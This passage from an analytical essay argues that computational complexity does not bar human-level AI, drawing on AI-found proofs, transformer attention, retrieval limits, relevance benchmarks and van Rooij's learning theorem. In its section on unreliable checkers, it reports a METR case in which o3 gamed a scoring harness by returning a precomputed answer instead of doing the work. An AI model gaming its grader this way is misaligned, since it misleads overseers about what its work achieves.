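Mathematics is a good test of the claim about computing requirements because there are so many possible proofs. A computer could in principle list all formal proofs in order of length until it found the one it wanted, but it would never reach the long ones. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, comes with 73,000 lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The figure is from *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Even with only two options for each line, there would be about $10^{22{,}000}$ texts of that length.

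A model that wrote all 73,000 lines in one go would need about a 99.999% chance of getting each line right to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. But Lean can check a proof in pieces, so the model can repair one piece without starting again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a larger example, in which Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about 440 lines for each. Andrew Wiles had published the proof in 1995, so Claude did not have to discover it, but it still had to fill in a great many steps.

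The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, required a new proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial that always reads between 0 and 1 and depends on a set of switches. Each group of up to *d* switches adds or subtracts a fixed amount when all of them are on. The conjecture states that if the reading varies, then flipping some single switch changes it noticeably on average, by an amount that depends on *d* and on how much the reading varies but not on how many switches there are. It follows that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most researchers had not expected such a speed-up to exist, so the achievement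 was proving it.

PSI, short for Physical Superintelligence, is a start-up whose research system ran several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day of its run, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Lean accepted. The instances could work in parallel, so the run's length doesn't show how much they searched, but no amount of parallel work could have covered more than a tiny fraction of the possible proofs. The proof builds on ideas from several human researchers, so the system also had good guidance from earlier mathematics. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the proof into four main steps for human readers. A machine that had found a valid string of symbols by chance would be unlikely to produce something so orderly.

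Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. Aaronson (2026) finds their techniques similar in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs first compress the computation and then use diagonalization, a classic method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Anthropic showed that an *n* × *n* permanent needs at least about $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ additions and multiplications for some constant *c*. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. OpenAI's Lean version is 440,000 lines long, six times as long as Anthropic's. These lengths are a poor measure of how much search the companies needed to find the proofs.

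More is public about an earlier result, which OpenAI announced in September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It is a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, and it settled a question open for some 90 years. OpenAI reached the proof 88 hours after launching the first agents and took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean, according to company figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Leech and colleagues mention swarms of 10,000 agents. If that many had worked on this problem for all 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 hours on it, or about a century of continuous work. By comparison, OpenAI produced most of its October results with a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

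Part of the guidance in September may have come from outside the model. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, complained that OpenAI first prompted the model after information about their work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but Buckmaster received no answer about training. Even knowing that a problem has a solution can save a lot of searching, so this case is weaker evidence of unaided judgement than the others.

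In some of the October proofs, a model avoided search altogether. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four colours are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points that others later reduced to 509. When OpenAI's model proved that five are not enough either, the complexity theorist William Gasarch assumed that it had searched for a larger network. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, admits he was wrong and sums up, "Searching has reached its limits; we need a new approach". The model instead showed that any colouring with five colours would lead to a more regular kind of colouring, and then that this regular kind cannot exist, a shortcut similar to the one in the domino puzzle.

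Only 78 of the model's 372 results were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find by testing one case after another. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements, for which checking individual cases is never enough.

Progress in mathematics depends on ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. To set a task that would be out of reach for AI, the physicist Matt von Hippel therefore picked a calculation in particle physics that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed computationally too hard. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude completed it within about a month of the challenge. Expert estimates of how much work a task needs can evidently be much too high.

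These results undermine a premise in the version of the argument that *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs, which lists playing Go and proving theorems among the tasks so hard that the best agent can do only slightly better than its rivals. Finding a proof of limited length is a typical NP problem, and a fast general method for it would be one of the great benefits of P = NP. Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity, recalls that in 2022 AI was far from being able to fill in the details of his proofs, and says he failed to imagine that it would be finding the proofs themselves within five years. AI does this without a method that is fast in all cases. Fortnow still thinks that P versus NP needs techniques AI will not invent on its own, and the model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the October problems. Theorem proving remains hard in general, but AI has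 still solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

### When the checker is unreliable or missing

A defender can reply that games and mathematics are special because results in them can be checked reliably and with little computation. The rules of chess determine who has won, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. This objection is serious because repeated sampling is useful only if something can pick out the good attempt, and AlphaZero could not have learned without the results of its games.

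Even in mathematics, a computer can check only part of the work. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to make sure that the statement is the intended one. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) worries more about a wrong formal statement than about bugs in Lean. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The model had therefore produced many good proofs before any computer checked them line by line, so its success did not depend entirely on an external checker while it was answering.

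Outside mathematics, some work is much easier to check than other work. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary, Parekh (2026) contrasts programming, where work can be tested automatically, with the much larger amount of office work that has no such test. The contrast is broadly right, though slightly too sharp, since a program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. No automatic test can show whether a business strategy is sound or a negotiation is going well, and the outcome may take years to appear.

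An imperfect checker becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. It would be excellent for easy questions, but suppose the model finds the right answer only once in a thousand attempts. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker accepts about 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't change this proportion. If the model is right once in a million attempts, only about one in 10,000 accepted answers is right, which makes the checker nearly useless.

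Experiments show the same difficulty. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to grade another's solutions and kept the solution with the highest grade. Accuracy improved as they increased the number of solutions to about 400, then began to fall, because a larger search was more likely to find a wrong solution that the grader rated highly. Brown and colleagues found a similar limit when they had no automatic test and chose the most common answer or used a learned grader. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts produced right answers to more of the problems.

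Training against an imperfect grader can make matters worse, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster version of a program. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned it without doing the calculation, so a worthless program received an excellent score. Errors like this limit how useful such a model is. They are less reassuring about safety, because a system that is good at deceiving its grader is not weak, and people may wrongly believe it is doing what they want.

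People also lack reliable checkers for strategy and negotiation, and they rely on experience, rough signs of progress and advice. AI systems can use all three, and they can often divide a task into parts that are easier to check than the whole. But some actions allow only one attempt. If the tea robot serves milk to a visitor with a milk allergy, it cannot undo the harm by trying again. With a single attempt, the formula for repeated sampling reduces to *p*, and the chance of success depends on the model's existing judgement, including its ability to identify which facts matter.

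## How language models select relevant information, and how well

A language model planning the visitor's tea might have the household's notes, a recipe and months of conversation to draw on, including a single remark about an allergy. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They select what to use mainly through an operation called attention, which scores how much each piece of the input should influence each of the others.

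### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by each of three learned tables of numbers to get three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query describes the information relevant to a token, the key describes the information the token contains, and the value is what it passes on. To measure how well a query matches a key, the transformer multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the results, which gives their dot product.

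To continue sensibly after the sentence "The cup on the shelf leaks, so replace it", the model has to connect "it" with the cup. Real queries often contain about a hundred numbers, but this example uses a query of only four for "it", (2, 2, 0, 1), and considers only three of the other words. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
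|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (3, 1, 5, 0) | 8 | 4 | 84% | (10, 0) |
| shelf | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 11% | (0, 10) |
| leaks | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4% | (5, 5) |

The dot product for "cup" is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 8. The program divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √4 = 2, so "cup" gets a score of 4. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. It raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "cup" a weight of 54.6/64.7, or about 84%. The program then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values. The result is about (8.65, 1.35), which is close to the value for "cup", and the model uses it to update its representation of "it".

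The formula for the whole input is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one to a row, so $QK^{\top}$ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. Each key contains *d* numbers, and the dot products are divided by the square root of *d* because vectors with more numbers tend to have larger dot products. Without the division, "cup" would get 98% of the weight in the example. When one token gets nearly all the weight, small changes to the learned tables hardly affect the result, so training gets little information about how to adjust them.

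Training adjusts these tables, along with the rest of the network, so that the model predicts the next token better. Developers do not write them. If drawing on "cup" helps to predict what follows "replace it", training strengthens that match. There is no rule that cups matter more than shelves, and in a sentence about dusting, "it" could draw mostly on "shelf".

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, each with its own three tables, and a large model has dozens of layers. A single head compares only pairs of tokens, so it can't directly test whether three facts matter together. But once the first layer has combined "milk" with the recipe, a later layer can compare the result with the remark about the allergy. The model can therefore build up groups of facts in steps, without checking every subset. It may still miss a group in which no pair looks promising, as in Bremermann's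 example of the two switches.

### What it costs to score every pair

*RealCLI* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that use a computer's command line, lists several models that accept a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. Scoring every token against every other takes $10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{12}$ dot products per head per layer, or about half as many if the model scores each token only against earlier ones. At $10^{12}$ per head, a model with 100 layers of 100 heads each needs $10^{16}$ dot products. If each dot product takes 256 operations, a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second needs about 43 minutes, and a thousand such chips need a few seconds.

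The work of attention quadruples when the input doubles, so long inputs take a lot of computation but remain tractable. Scoring every subset of a million tokens would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ scores, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Attention instead compares tokens in pairs, much like testing a million facts two at a time, which a computer can do.

Sparse attention cuts the work further. In DeepSeek's version, a quick, rough scoring step picks the *k* tokens that look most useful to each token, and full attention then covers only those. With *k* = 2,000 and a million tokens, a head calculates two billion full scores instead of a trillion. The rough step still covers every pair, but with much less computation for each. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark for database questions, describes the total computation as nearly proportional to input length and the output quality as comparable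 to that of full attention.

A token that the rough step leaves out gets no weight in that layer, whereas full attention would have given it a little. Suppose the visitor mentioned months ago that ice cream makes them ill. If this remark ranks 2,001st in the rough scoring, the model will miss it unless another layer picks it up. Good average results are reassuring about common cases, but less so about the rare fact that looks unimportant until it matters, the kind that worried Fodor.

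### Small kiwis

A simple way to test a model's judgement of relevance is to add something irrelevant to a problem it can solve. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes an early test from 2023, in which Shi and colleagues added plausible but useless sentences to school maths problems and often caused models to answer wrongly. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried a subtler version. In their best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The small ones still count, so he has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on problems with such clauses.

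These scores come from models that are now old, as does the result in *BanglaMATH* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on Bengali school problems when the problems included two irrelevant details. But *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* still found the effect in September 2026, and its controls help explain it. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when a problem had an extra clause that seemed to call for a calculation, and by five to seven when the same number appeared in a purely descriptive clause. Extra text without any number made no measurable difference.

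The models therefore treated numbers as relevant, and more so when the wording suggested arithmetic. Their errors were not merely due to the problem being longer. This heuristic usually works in school problems, and children use it too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an age.

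Harder tests make irrelevant details more difficult to spot. *DAGGER* (2026) adds facts about the same kind of object the question asks about, but belonging to someone else, such as a neighbour's apples. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses long documents that copy a problem's topic, style and typical pitfalls without changing the answer. Everyday information is more like these additions than like a random sentence. The research proofs of 2026 suggest that a stray number no longer often misleads the strongest models, although the statement of an open problem contains few irrelevant details.

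### A needle that shares no words with the question

Another kind of test hides one useful sentence, the "needle", in a long text. In the first such tests, the question repeated words from the needle, so a model could find it by matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut. Its needle might state that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and use that knowledge while searching.

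GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The later GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues also found that the needle was easier to find when it shared words with the question, and harder to find when an irrelevant sentence contained the question's key word.

The softmax formula suggests one reason why models find relevant information less reliably in longer texts. Suppose the needle has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. The needle gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but less than 9% among 32,000, because the many tiny weights add up. To get back to 75%, its score would have to rise to about 11.5. A sharper match can therefore make up for a much longer text, since the required score grows only with the logarithm of the length. But an indirect link between an opera house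 and a city may not produce a sharp enough match.

Small models still do badly on NoLiMa, especially when the input is long. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, scores 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. Adjusting how a model encodes token positions based on the question raised the larger Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

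Larger models have improved a great deal. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, or more than 200,000 tokens, in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. In one version, the text states that a character is vegan and, somewhere else, that brandade is made with salted cod. The model has to say who cannot eat brandade and cite both lines. Gemini 3 Flash cited each line more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the vegan 65% of the time and the line about brandade only 21%. A model may already know what brandade contains, so a missing citation does not always mean that it failed to find the fact.

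Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tested models with false statements, for instance that falafel contains minced lamb. A model can only answer these questions as intended if it uses the text instead of what it learned in training. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained fairly accurate. The open model GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. Models therefore vary widely in how well they let the context override what they learned in training, but some do this well.

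How a question is asked also affects what a model finds. When the researchers asked for line numbers as well as an answer, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on long texts rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. The relevant sentence was in the input either way, but the models often did not use it unless they were asked for line numbers.

### Finding documents by their position in space

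Even a million tokens cannot hold a large company's files, let alone the web. To search these, many systems use embeddings. An embedding represents a passage as a vector, often of about 1,000 numbers, and is learned so that passages useful for the same purposes lie close together. A passage about dairy intolerance would lie near the question "Can this visitor drink milk?" even if they shared no words. The system turns the question into a vector too and returns the nearest passages.

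Comparing a question with a billion passages one by one would be slow. An approximate nearest-neighbour index avoids this by grouping similar vectors in advance. If it sorts a billion vectors into 30,000 groups, the program can compare the question with the centre of each group and then search only the ten nearest groups. That takes about 360,000 comparisons instead of a billion. The search is slightly less accurate, because the program may miss a good passage that lies just inside a group it didn't search.

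This method has a proven limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if some question must be able to retrieve any possible set of *k* documents out of *n*, with every document in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. They proved that the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

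$$d \geq \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. Two different sets require questions whose vectors lie clearly apart, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many of these.

A million documents contain about $10^{442}$ different sets of 100. With γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 425 dimensions to retrieve all of them, and at least 3,296 to retrieve all sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,000 dimensions. Combinatorial explosion therefore limits what an embedding can select, but the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of sets, so $10^{442}$ sets give a minimum of 425 dimensions. In a small test, Weller and colleagues found a real requirement several times higher than the minimum, even when they fitted the vectors directly to the answers.

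The researchers also built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles listing what people like. Its 1,000 questions are as simple as "Who likes apples?", and each has two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, a size chosen so that the questions cover nearly every possible pair. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their first 100 results. BM25, a traditional method that matches words, was nearly perfect. In a smaller version with only the 46 relevant profiles, BM25's score fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words.

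The theorem cannot be the main explanation for these failures. Vectors of only 12 numbers can solve the small version if a program fits them directly to the answers, yet the models failed with vectors of thousands of numbers. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) makes the same distinction between what the geometry allows and what a model learns. The geometry sets only an upper limit, and a model still has to learn where to place each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. It used attention, which compares each question with the words in each profile, to solve a task that was too hard for models that compare two fixed summaries.

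Research in 2026 has confirmed the weakness of single vectors and made progress in working around it. A multi-vector system stores a vector for each token and finds the best match for each part of the question. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections a single vector needs exponentially many numbers, while a multi-vector system needs only polynomially many. On ANDOR, a benchmark built from such cases, current single-vector models did poorly and gained little from further training, while multi-vector models improved substantially. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that results on artificial collections do not show that multi-vector search is better at every task. Multi-vector search also takes more storage and computation.

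### Deciding what to look up

Questions that depend on several facts are harder in practice. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for answers to 2,255 questions, each of which required two to four facts. The ten highest-ranked passages contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. With those ten passages, GPT-5 correctly answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions. It answered 86% correctly when given all the articles containing the necessary facts, mixed with twenty others, although this task was easier because it did not require searching all 609 articles.

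Another example is the question "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" One sentence says that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and another says that Himalaya Inc. launched the FitBand. The second sentence does not mention Mumbai, so its relevance is only recognisable after reading the first. A single search for passages similar to the question cannot take that into account. Returning more passages is a poor remedy. In texts of a million characters, the search had to return over 200,000 characters, about a fifth of the text, to be sure of including both facts for similar two-step questions.

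Returning more passages also brings in more misleading ones. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that on NoLiMa, irrelevant passages that a search system had ranked highly did more harm than random ones, even though the correct passage was always present. If a question mentions Dresden, a passage about the city's football club is more likely to lead to a wrong answer than a passage about cheese, because it resembles the question more. On different tasks, however, the same paper found that a model did better with selected passages than with the whole text. Whether to search or to read everything depends on how well the search works and how much irrelevant passages affect the model's answers.

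An AI agent can search in steps instead. For example, it can look up companies based in Mumbai, read that Himalaya Inc. is one of them and then search for its products. Current agents also open files, follow references and keep notes. An agent can therefore reach a distant fact through a series of searches that each look reasonable, without trying every pair of facts.

Someone or something has to decide what to look up, as the person who typed "banana" and "mandolin" into a search engine did. A language model produces a search query the same way it produces any other text, from what it has learned about which words tend to follow such a task. If it has learned that hosts ask about allergies, it may search the household's notes for the visitor's name before it makes the tea. If it doesn't make that search, even a perfect index won't help. Tests in which someone else supplies the question can't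 measure whether the model would have searched for the right thing on its own.

### Games without instructions

Most written tests may also overstate how well models select relevant information, because the person who writes a prompt has already left out nearly everything irrelevant, and the model may have been trained on similar prompts. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to models as a written task, and Dennett's robots, a standard illustration of the problem, appear in a great many texts.

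The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks for general intelligence, designed one that largely avoids both weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, most of them secret. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. There are no instructions, words or stated goals, so the player has to find out which objects matter, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what earlier levels introduced.

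Blind search performs poorly. A game that allows all the actions has about 4,100 options per turn and more than $10^{36}$ sequences of ten turns, though many have the same effect. Each level is scored by dividing the human number of actions by the player's number and squaring the result, with a small, capped bonus for beating people. By this formula, a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs ten scores 1%. The official test stops a system after five times the human number of actions, so a system that uses its whole allowance scores at most 4%.

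The foundation states that humans can solve all the games. By this it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, not that an average person could. In March 2026 the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and others scored as little as 0.1%. With a strategy that researchers had prepared by hand, the same model went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. It could evidently read the grid and follow a good strategy but could not find one itself.

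Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the same amount of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one. At least part of this gap probably comes from notes that left out something the model later needed. The model was therefore better at finding out what mattered in a game than at predicting what would matter later.

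GPT-6 Astra still took impressive notes. In one game, it invented a shorthand to record where each control was, which coloured part it lengthened or shortened, and in what order to use the controls. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games the systems solved, and reports that this is still true of brute-force methods.

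The model went further when it had access to a programming tool. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and then a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Jaeger and colleagues had argued that no algorithm fully captures how living things turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones. The model did something similar on a small scale when it picked out what mattered on an unexplained screen, wrote it down as rules, and used an ordinary search to solve the resulting well-defined problem.

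Other agents have had success with a more systematic approach. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that records every image and accepts a hypothesis about the rules only if it fits the whole record. This saves actions, because the agent can often use past observations to reject a false hypothesis without testing it in the game. The games on this leaderboard are easier, and ARC Prize does not check the scores.

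Finding the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game is much easier than finding what matters in a kitchen. In a game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect. There are few possible actions, and reaching a winning state produces a clear signal. The designers put the objects there for a purpose and made sure a person could finish within about twenty minutes. No game depends on facts from beyond the game, such as what a visitor said last winter or whether it is -100°C outside. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. They are closed domains, like chess, but the player does not know the rules at the start.

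Training on similar games may also have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt did not mention it. The new version's private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but does not rule it out.

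### Where the standard of relevance comes from

A defender of the criterion claim can accept all these results and still reply that learning has avoided the question of how a machine could tell what is relevant. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models face a "prediction frame problem" because they are tied to the data and symbols of their training and cannot keep learning as language changes. Attention also weighs only what is already in the input. If a person selects the documents, writes the question and decides what counts as success, that person has done much of the work that Fodor and Dreyfus thought machines could not do. This describes many uses of language models well, but it fits agents less well because they gather their own information. The notes in ARC-AGI-3 also let a model use rules it discovered after training, but they do not change the model itself. Unless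 someone saves the notes, the model starts the next game without them.

It is also plausible that models have learned from people what counts as relevant. Human writing records what people found worth mentioning. Recipes warn about boiling water but do not report that the walls kept their colour, and a story mentions a spoon in a cup only if the spoon will matter. A model that learns to predict such texts picks up millions of these choices. This would explain why models handle everyday situations so well, and also why they subtract the small kiwis, since a number in a school problem nearly always matters. In spring 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argued that models reason well only where their training covers the subject and gives exact feedback. If models do learn relevance from human writing, we should expect failures in situations that people have seldom written about.

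Borrowing can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaZero learned which features of a chess position matter without any human games. It had a goal and feedback on whether it had reached it. Given a goal, a fact is relevant if changing it would change which action is best. Nobody can check every fact against this definition, but training can reward a system for using the facts that led to good results, and the system can then recognise similar facts elsewhere. The best argument that learning has supplied a standard of relevance is that this method has worked in chess, in mathematics and now in games whose goal the player has to discover. However, the method depends on feedback, which is slow and ambiguous for a friendship or a ten-year plan.

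Each account fits part of the evidence. Language models probably learn most of their everyday judgement from human text, and training on tasks with clear results adds to it. Neither source provides a general definition of relevance or a guarantee that the model will notice the one fact that matters. But people have no such definition or guarantee either, and they too learn much of what matters from others. The criterion claim is therefore wrong about what machines can do in principle. Learned judgement may still fail too often in open domains to be of much use. That depends on error rates, which have fallen quickly in these tests, though nobody has measured them in a setting as open as ordinary life.

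## Proofs that human-level AI is out of computational reach

Error rates can fall only so far if learning human behaviour is intractable. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that it is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Their "Ingenia Theorem" is more precise than most versions of the argument from limited computing power. Because it is about learning, it would also apply to the neural networks that avoided the limits of exhaustive search.

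### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and works under ideal conditions. Ingenia's examples of human behaviour contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, for free. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They reason that if Ingenia cannot find such a program, real engineers with messy data from the internet have even less chance.

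Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia draws the examples from a distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, which determines how often each pair comes up. The finished program can be no longer than a limit *K*, which represents the available memory. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of that length for an algorithm *A* such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

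The situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, and *A*(*s*) is what the algorithm does in that situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a person might display in situation *s*. The fraction is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random would look human. The algorithm has to beat chance by ε(*n*), and Ingenia's method has to find such an algorithm with probability at least δ(*n*). Both can shrink as situations get longer, provided they eventually stay above $1/n^d$ for some fixed *d*.

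This standard is very low. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours would look human in any given situation, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long (*n* = 100) and both ε and δ are 1/*n*, Ingenia needs only a 1% chance of finding an algorithm that is right 2% of the time.

### Perfect or no better than chance

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for a problem that theorists already consider intractable. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and it guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size *k* or less always predicts *y* correctly from *x*, or no program of that size is right with a probability greater than

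$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n^{1-c}}},$$

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = ½ and *n* = 10,000, the best program's advantage over tossing a coin would be less than one in $10^{30}$. The task is to find out which case applies.

The cases are very different but hard to tell apart. For example, if *y* is one bit of what a cipher produces from *x*, a short program that contains the key predicts it perfectly, but to anyone without the key the bits look like coin tosses. So failing to find a good program does not show that there is none. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara that telling the cases apart is intractable. Like most such results, it assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast method, even one that makes random choices.

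Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the right one of two possible behaviours, and test the resulting algorithm on new pairs. If a perfect program exists and δ is 1%, running the method 500 times gives a 99% chance of finding at least one algorithm that beats chance. If no program can beat chance noticeably, all 500 runs will fail. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such method can exist.

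### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They accept that learning may work for very simple situations, but they expect the time and number of examples it needs to grow astronomically as situations approach the complexity of real life. They therefore call systems that seem human-like "decoys", whose errors "cannot be contained to be small". They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a feasible way to learn the pieces and put them together would also be a feasible way to learn the whole.

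The team has made a stronger claim in public. On Radboud University's website, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even if companies use astronomical resources. This would be a fair summary if the computation required really doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation, as it does for a truth table with every extra statement.

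Van Rooij and colleagues also write that however much AI improves, it will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". That would be true even of an excellent system. There are about $10^{30}$ situations of 100 bits, so a system that failed in only one in a million would still be wrong in about $10^{24}$ of them. A system's reliability depends on how often those situations come up. The theorem accounts for this by drawing situations from $\mathcal{D}$, but its conclusion is then very strong. Applied to human behaviour, it would mean that no feasible method can reliably do even slightly better than chance once situations are long enough.

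Language models seem to do much better than chance. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would pick the correct next token of a human text once in 100,000 tries, and real models are right far more often, even after thousands of words. No result for texts of a particular length can refute a theorem about what happens as length increases without limit, but the models' success is a good reason to ask whether the theorem is about human behaviour at all.

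### One symbol for two distributions

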